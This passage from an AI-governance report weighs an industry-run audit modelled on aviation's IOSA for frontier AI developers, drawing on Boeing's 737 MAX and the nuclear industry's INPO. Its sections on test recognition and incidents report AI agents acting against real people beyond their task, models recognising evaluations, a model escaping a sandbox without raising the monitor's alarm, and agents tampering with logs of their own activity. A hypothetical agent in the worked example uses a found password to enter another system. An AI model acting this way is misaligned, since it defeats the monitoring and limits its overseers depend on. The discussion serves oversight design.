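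| California's law, in force, and New York's, from January 2027 | Each company, within legal requirements | No outside auditor required | Safety frameworks and model reports | Fines |
| Three federal bills, not law | The government under SAFE AI; no binding standard under FRONTIER | Government staff under SAFE AI; private verifiers under the others | Transparency reports under FRONTIER | The government can block the model |

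## Whether a developer-run audit could do the same for AI

In a developer-run audit, AI developers collectively set the standards and rules, whoever carries out the inspections. Most of the arguments for and against such an arrangement are about self-regulation, private auditors or insurance in general, not IOSA specifically. They are still relevant to an AI audit modelled on IOSA, though several of the writers favour an audit that developers would pay for but not control.

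### What developers could offer

The people who know most about making advanced models safe mostly work for the companies that build them. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, argues that governments should therefore require developers to work out adequate safety practices, and should learn from the developers as they do. It also calls for close oversight, because developers would not bear the full consequences of any harm their systems did to outsiders. These points support letting developers draft a standard more than they support letting them judge who meets it.

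Developers could also act before legislatures do. Congress has passed none of the bills that would require audits. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggests that self-regulation may help build the infrastructure that formal rules later need, but expects that it won't be enough alone. Some of the groundwork already exists. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* lists voluntary commitments, government testing before release and several state laws.

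IATA's example is less encouraging on speed, because it took nearly nine years to get from the first designs to having every member on the registry. An AI audit would have far fewer companies to bring in, which would make it faster if they agreed with one another.

A private standard can apply across borders more easily than a law can. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the 20 jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. For example, 17 of them define which models they regulate. Of these, 15 use a written description or the kind of content a model produces, and only the European Union and South Korea use a measurable property of the model. If all 20 accepted one audit, a developer would not have to prove the same thing to each one separately.

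Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed a different solution to the border problem in *International governance of civilian AI*. An international body would certify countries, not companies, and countries could refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. The proposal is closer to ICAO's audits of states than to IOSA. It also requires each country to have a regulator good enough to earn certification.

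### Few firms, strong rivalry and no settled standard

IATA has hundreds of members, so no single airline has much power over the manual. In a body of about six AI developers, each would know which company a proposed requirement would hurt, and any of them could threaten to leave.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, measured this concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. They assumed two developers with a quarter of the market each and four with an eighth:

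2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875

The figure they used for US air transport was 1,030.

Rivalry between developers makes agreement harder. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that developers racing for market share spend too little on preventing rare disasters. A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, which gives them a reason to police one another but also tempts each to cut corners and rely on the others' caution. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a commercial interest in the insurance rules the paper recommends, but the free-rider problem exists whether or not insurance is the right solution.

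Good intentions would not fully solve the problem. Suppose each of six careful developers has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. Trout calls this the "unilateralist's curse", a term from philosophy. A second opinion from an outside auditor would help, provided the auditor did not share the developer's blind spots.

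The lack of a settled standard may be the hardest of the three problems. IATA could build its manual on ICAO's annexes, whereas *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes the standards and evaluation methods for frontier AI as being at an early stage. Developers who wrote a manual today would have little to draw on beyond their own safety frameworks and the EU's code of practice, so they might require practices that nobody has shown to work.

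### Auditing a company and testing a model

Auditors can examine how a company works, including who can stop a release, who can copy the model, and what staff do when something goes wrong. They can also examine how a model behaves by giving it tasks and studying what it does. IOSA consists almost entirely of examining how a company works.

Tests of a model can be misleading without an audit of the company. Brundage and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), point out that a model can cause harm even if its developer uses it only internally, and that the risk depends on computing hardware and management as well as on the model. Most outside checks in AI so far cover narrow technical claims, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* finds little evidence that they extend to company-wide governance. An IOSA-style audit would be most useful for checking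 that governance.

Stein and colleagues asked which of these jobs governments should do themselves. They compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American, ranging from aircraft certification to company accounts. Public bodies did more of the auditing where potential harm was high, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive and companies' claims were costly to verify. They therefore recommend that government take a direct part in the most critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could examine governance and security and run simpler tests.

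Stein and colleagues described how the nine regimes divide the work but did not measure how well each prevents harm, so their recommendation rests on AI's resemblance to other risky industries. Following it would also be expensive. They counted about 1,800 public staff involved in US aircraft certification, which scales to 600 to 900 for an industry the size of American generative AI in 2024.

Brundage and colleagues also favour private auditors, partly because governments struggle to match private salaries. But they want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, with standards that the government approves. IATA does this job itself in IOSA. Neither proposal would give developers as much control over the auditors as IATA has over IOSA's.

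### No licence underneath

Airlines audited under IOSA also need a government licence, so a state inspector may catch what IATA's auditors miss. In the United States, a developer needs no licence to train or release a model.

A developer-run audit would therefore have to do more than IOSA does. An AI auditor would have almost nothing like a pilot's licence or an aircraft's design certificate to rely on, and for some risks the audit might be the only outside check.

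Supporters can reply that an audit is most useful where there is no other check, and that governments can build on it later. *Frontier AI Regulation* notes that self-regulation and certification often become the basis for other rules. The European Commission can already order a developer to withdraw a model. But in Gujarat, honest audits seem to have worked because a regulator was ready to act on them. In a country with no such regulator, an auditor who found a dangerous model could publish a warning and remove the developer from a registry, but the developer could go on selling the model.

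### The Boeing precedent

IOSA applies to airlines, which fly aircraft that other companies designed. A frontier developer designs its model and usually also runs it for customers, so it resembles both an aircraft manufacturer and an airline. The FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is the closer precedent for the manufacturing side.

The FAA allows some of a manufacturer's own employees, known as authorized representatives, to check designs on its behalf. According to Brundage and colleagues, this delegation had grown until Boeing certified 96 per cent of the parts for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly.

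In an internal survey, 39 per cent of Boeing's representatives perceived undue pressure from management and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported a safety concern. A congressional committee documented several cases in which representatives failed to pass important information to the FAA, according to a passage from its report that AirInsight published.

The FAA was also at fault. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) says that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" as well as Boeing's technical errors and lack of transparency. Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems later that year.

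Developers' internal safety reviews closely resemble this delegation, except that in most cases no regulator like the FAA oversees them. A developer-run audit with outside inspectors would be an improvement, because the inspectors would not answer to managers with a release date to meet. But it would not remove the second weakness. Brundage and colleagues warn that overseers without expertise of their own can become "rubber stamps", and a government that left the whole job to industry would have little reason to develop that expertise.

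A defender of the developer-run audit could add that a developer's rivals have a reason to want a strict inspection, which Boeing's employees did not. But rivals might also exaggerate faults or look for trade secrets. Developers would probably refuse to show their training methods to a competitor's staff, so the inspectors would have to come from elsewhere.

### Standards without an accident record

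Many airline requirements come from investigations of earlier crashes, and researchers can at least try to compare an airline audit with accident rates. Trout notes that no AI accident on the scale experts warn about has happened yet. Developers therefore have to choose standards for preventing a catastrophe without having investigated one.

A clean record would not show that the standards worked, either. If six developers each went five years without a catastrophe, the record would cover 30 developer-years. When something has not happened in *n* independent years, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its yearly probability is about 3 ÷ *n*, which here is 10 per cent. The record would be compatible with anything from almost no risk to a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe at each developer every year.

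Near-misses are a better source of evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had one in 2026. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AI agents in a hacking test used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. This was one of several such incidents across the sector. They are common enough to learn from, and the lessons can be specific, such as limiting an agent's internet access during tests.

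However, the number of reported incidents depends on how hard a company looks for them and how willing it is to report them. A careful developer might therefore report more than a careless one, as may have happened with pollution reports under Responsible Care. Instead of comparing totals, auditors could check what share of known incidents each company reported.

### Registration that outlasts the model

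A developer that released a major model every three months would release eight during a two-year IOSA registration. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it.

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) recommends basing certification on governance criteria that will remain useful and adjusting the technical criteria as the technology changes. A rule that someone outside the product team must approve each release can stay the same for years, though the tests that person relies on may need to change with every model.

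Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine governance and safety culture in depth at intervals, carry out an extra review after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily. Each conclusion would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse once they were no longer met. IATA can similarly order an extra audit after a serious event, though its process is slower. The short life of AI models therefore makes an audit more expensive but does not rule it out.

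### Models that recognise tests

Testing the models themselves is becoming less reliable because some models recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, a problem AISI calls evaluation awareness. An airline crew may also fly more carefully with an auditor on board, but the auditor can check the airline's flight recordings from other days. If a model behaves well only in tests, there may be little evidence of this until after its release.

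In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues said in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. Auditors therefore cannot assume that a model is unaware of them. The 96 per cent is not a rate of deception, however, because a model that suspects a test does not necessarily behave differently.

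Auditors also have less written reasoning to read. When AISI gave models maths problems without letting them write down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models managed only problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

In another experiment, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach. A program monitored the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes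 that needed the most complex actions.

Researchers have two main replies. One is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably tell apart from real use. The paper came out in April, before AISI reported the results for Mythos 5.2, so newer models may be better at spotting such scenarios. The other reply is to look inside the model. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for developers, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

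Test recognition does much less damage to an audit of company practices. A model cannot change what an engineer tells an interviewer or who signed a release form, but it might be able to change a log. 凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own activity, so an auditor who relies on logs should check that the company stores them where its agents cannot alter them.

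### What a developer would lose by staying out

Airlines stay on the IOSA registry partly because their business partners rely on it. AI developers mostly sell directly to customers, and a popular developer could probably leave a registry without losing many of them.

Business customers could supply some of the missing pressure. Trout argues that they find it very hard to judge an AI system's risks themselves, so a trustworthy certificate would help them. Developers also practically need general liability and cyber insurance to sell to large companies. If insurers insisted on registration, an unregistered developer would struggle to sell to them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems.

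Limiting access to computer chips would be a far stronger incentive to comply, because no frontier developer could ignore that threat. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments might stop a company that breaks the rules from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips.

Developers could not organise such a sanction themselves without legal risk. US competition law forbids unreasonable restraints on trade, and an agreement with chip suppliers to cut off an unregistered rival would look like a boycott. A safety motive might not help. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes a US Supreme Court case about the argument that price competition between engineers was unsafe. The court called that argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the competition laws.

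Joint pauses raise a similar problem. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) examines a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which developers pause some of their work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The legal risk is small if each company, under public pressure, decides for itself whether to pause. But if the companies sign a contract to pause, a court might treat it as an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

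IOSA suggests a way round the problem. IATA publishes an airline's status, and each partner decides what to do about it. Developers could set up a registry on the same terms, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* accepts that competitors may work together if they follow the right legal procedures. However, most of the sanctions developers can lawfully impose are weak, and a government would have to impose or authorise stronger ones.

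### The nuclear institute

The US nuclear industry has a form of self-regulation that may suit AI better than IOSA does. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the public turned against the whole industry. The companies that ran nuclear plants concluded that they were "hostages of each other", a phrase Trout quotes, and created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants.

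INPO collects operating data continuously and periodically sends inspection teams, which include staff from other plants, to each plant. It gives the operators report cards and recommendations. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, as calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

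Day to day, INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but it is also backed by stronger pressure from the industry's insurer and the NRC. The insurer, which the plant operators own together, sells policies only to INPO members and uses the inspection results when it sets premiums. The NRC can revoke a plant's licence. According to a history that Trout cites, INPO once got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the NRC.

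INPO's record is good but hard to interpret. Camacho writes that the United States has had no nuclear accident since 1979, and that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 1998 that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. But the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so the improvement cannot all be credited to INPO. Insurance alone was not enough to prevent the accident, since an ordinary insurer already covered plant operators against claims from the public when it happened.

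INPO also offers clearer evidence than IOSA does of an industry check substituting for government oversight. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. Nieh has justified a plan to cut government inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Morris considers the two bodies complementary, and that may be right today. But if INPO's standards slipped after the cuts, fewer government inspectors would be there to notice.

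Getting new companies to join is a further problem. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Several others said they might join later, and one said it was too early to commit. Morris thought start-ups tend to question anything that does not directly help them make money. AI also has many young companies, and it has had no accident like Three Mile Island to persuade them to join such a programme.

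Most US utilities had local monopolies in 1979, so an engineer from one nuclear plant could inspect another without helping a competitor, but AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. The United States also has no equivalent of the NRC for AI. Trout sees the beginnings of an INPO in the Frontier Model Forum but thinks the Forum has "a very long way to go".

Trout proposes that governments require developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer that would inspect them and set minimum safety measures. The law could also protect their cooperation on safety from competition lawsuits. Developers might not buy this cover voluntarily, because the most any company can insure seems to be about $20 billion and the largest developers have assets worth hundreds of billions. A much costlier disaster would exceed the policy anyway. The insurer's influence would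 therefore depend on the law requiring the insurance.

### One requirement worked through

Incident reporting is a good candidate for a first AI standard, because auditors can check it without testing a model. Written in the style of IATA's manual, a requirement might read:

> The developer shall keep a list of reportable events that covers research and internal use as well as released products. It shall record each reportable event in a central register within 24 hours of discovering it and shall notify the audit body within 72 hours.

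The developer has to write the list before anything goes wrong, so that staff cannot decide afterwards that an embarrassing event did not count. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) attributes this advice to Ortega, who studied incident reporting in nuclear power and aviation. The list might include an agent acting outside its test environment, an outsider gaining access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and a safety monitor failing for more than an hour. The 72-hour limit matches New York's law.

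**Evidence.** As in IOSA, the developer must have both documented and implemented the requirement. Checking the documents is simple. To check implementation, the auditors should look for events outside the register, because it won't show which ones are missing. They can use sources that Brundage and colleagues list for auditors, such as system logs, staff messages, user complaints and letters from outside researchers. They should search these in random order until they have found 30 events that meet the definition, then check whether each one is in the register.

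If the developer fails to record 10 per cent of reportable events, a sample of 30 reportable events has a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one that went unrecorded. If it fails to record 5 per cent, the chance is 79 per cent. The auditors also interview engineers, including junior ones, about what they would do if an agent misbehaved late on a Friday.

**Finding.** Suppose two of the 30 events are missing. In one of them, an agent in a research test found a password and used it to enter another system. The engineers blocked the agent and discussed the event in their team's chat, but nobody recorded it. The auditors enter a Finding that the developer documented the requirement but did not implement it in research. They name the two events and attach the chat messages as evidence.

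**Correction.** The developer traces the cause. Alerts from research tests go only to the research team, and nobody there is responsible for comparing them with the list. The deadlines below are shorter than IATA's because AI systems change faster than airlines:

| Days after the closing meeting | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 3 | The developer reports the two missed events |
| 14 | It agrees a correction plan with the audit body |
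| 45 | Research alerts feed the central register, a named manager checks them, and staff have searched the past year's alerts for other missed events |
| 90 | The auditors draw 30 new events and close the Finding if all of them are in the register |

Even with 30 out of 30, the developer could still be missing up to about 10 per cent of events, by the same rule as for catastrophes, so the auditors would take another sample at the next audit.

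AISI's response to its own incident shows that an organisation can move this quickly. It reported the incident in August 2026, paused its riskiest hacking tests, and promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of its test design. By 1 October it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, but AISI itself announced that it had met its commitments. In the example, an outside auditor would have to confirm that the commitments had been met.

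**Sanction.** The public registry would list the developer as provisional from the closing meeting until the auditors closed the Finding. If the developer missed the 90-day deadline, the audit body would suspend it, and customers and insurers would each decide how to respond. The audit body could not fine the developer or take its models off the market. If one of the missed events was also a reportable incident under New York's law, the state could seek a penalty.
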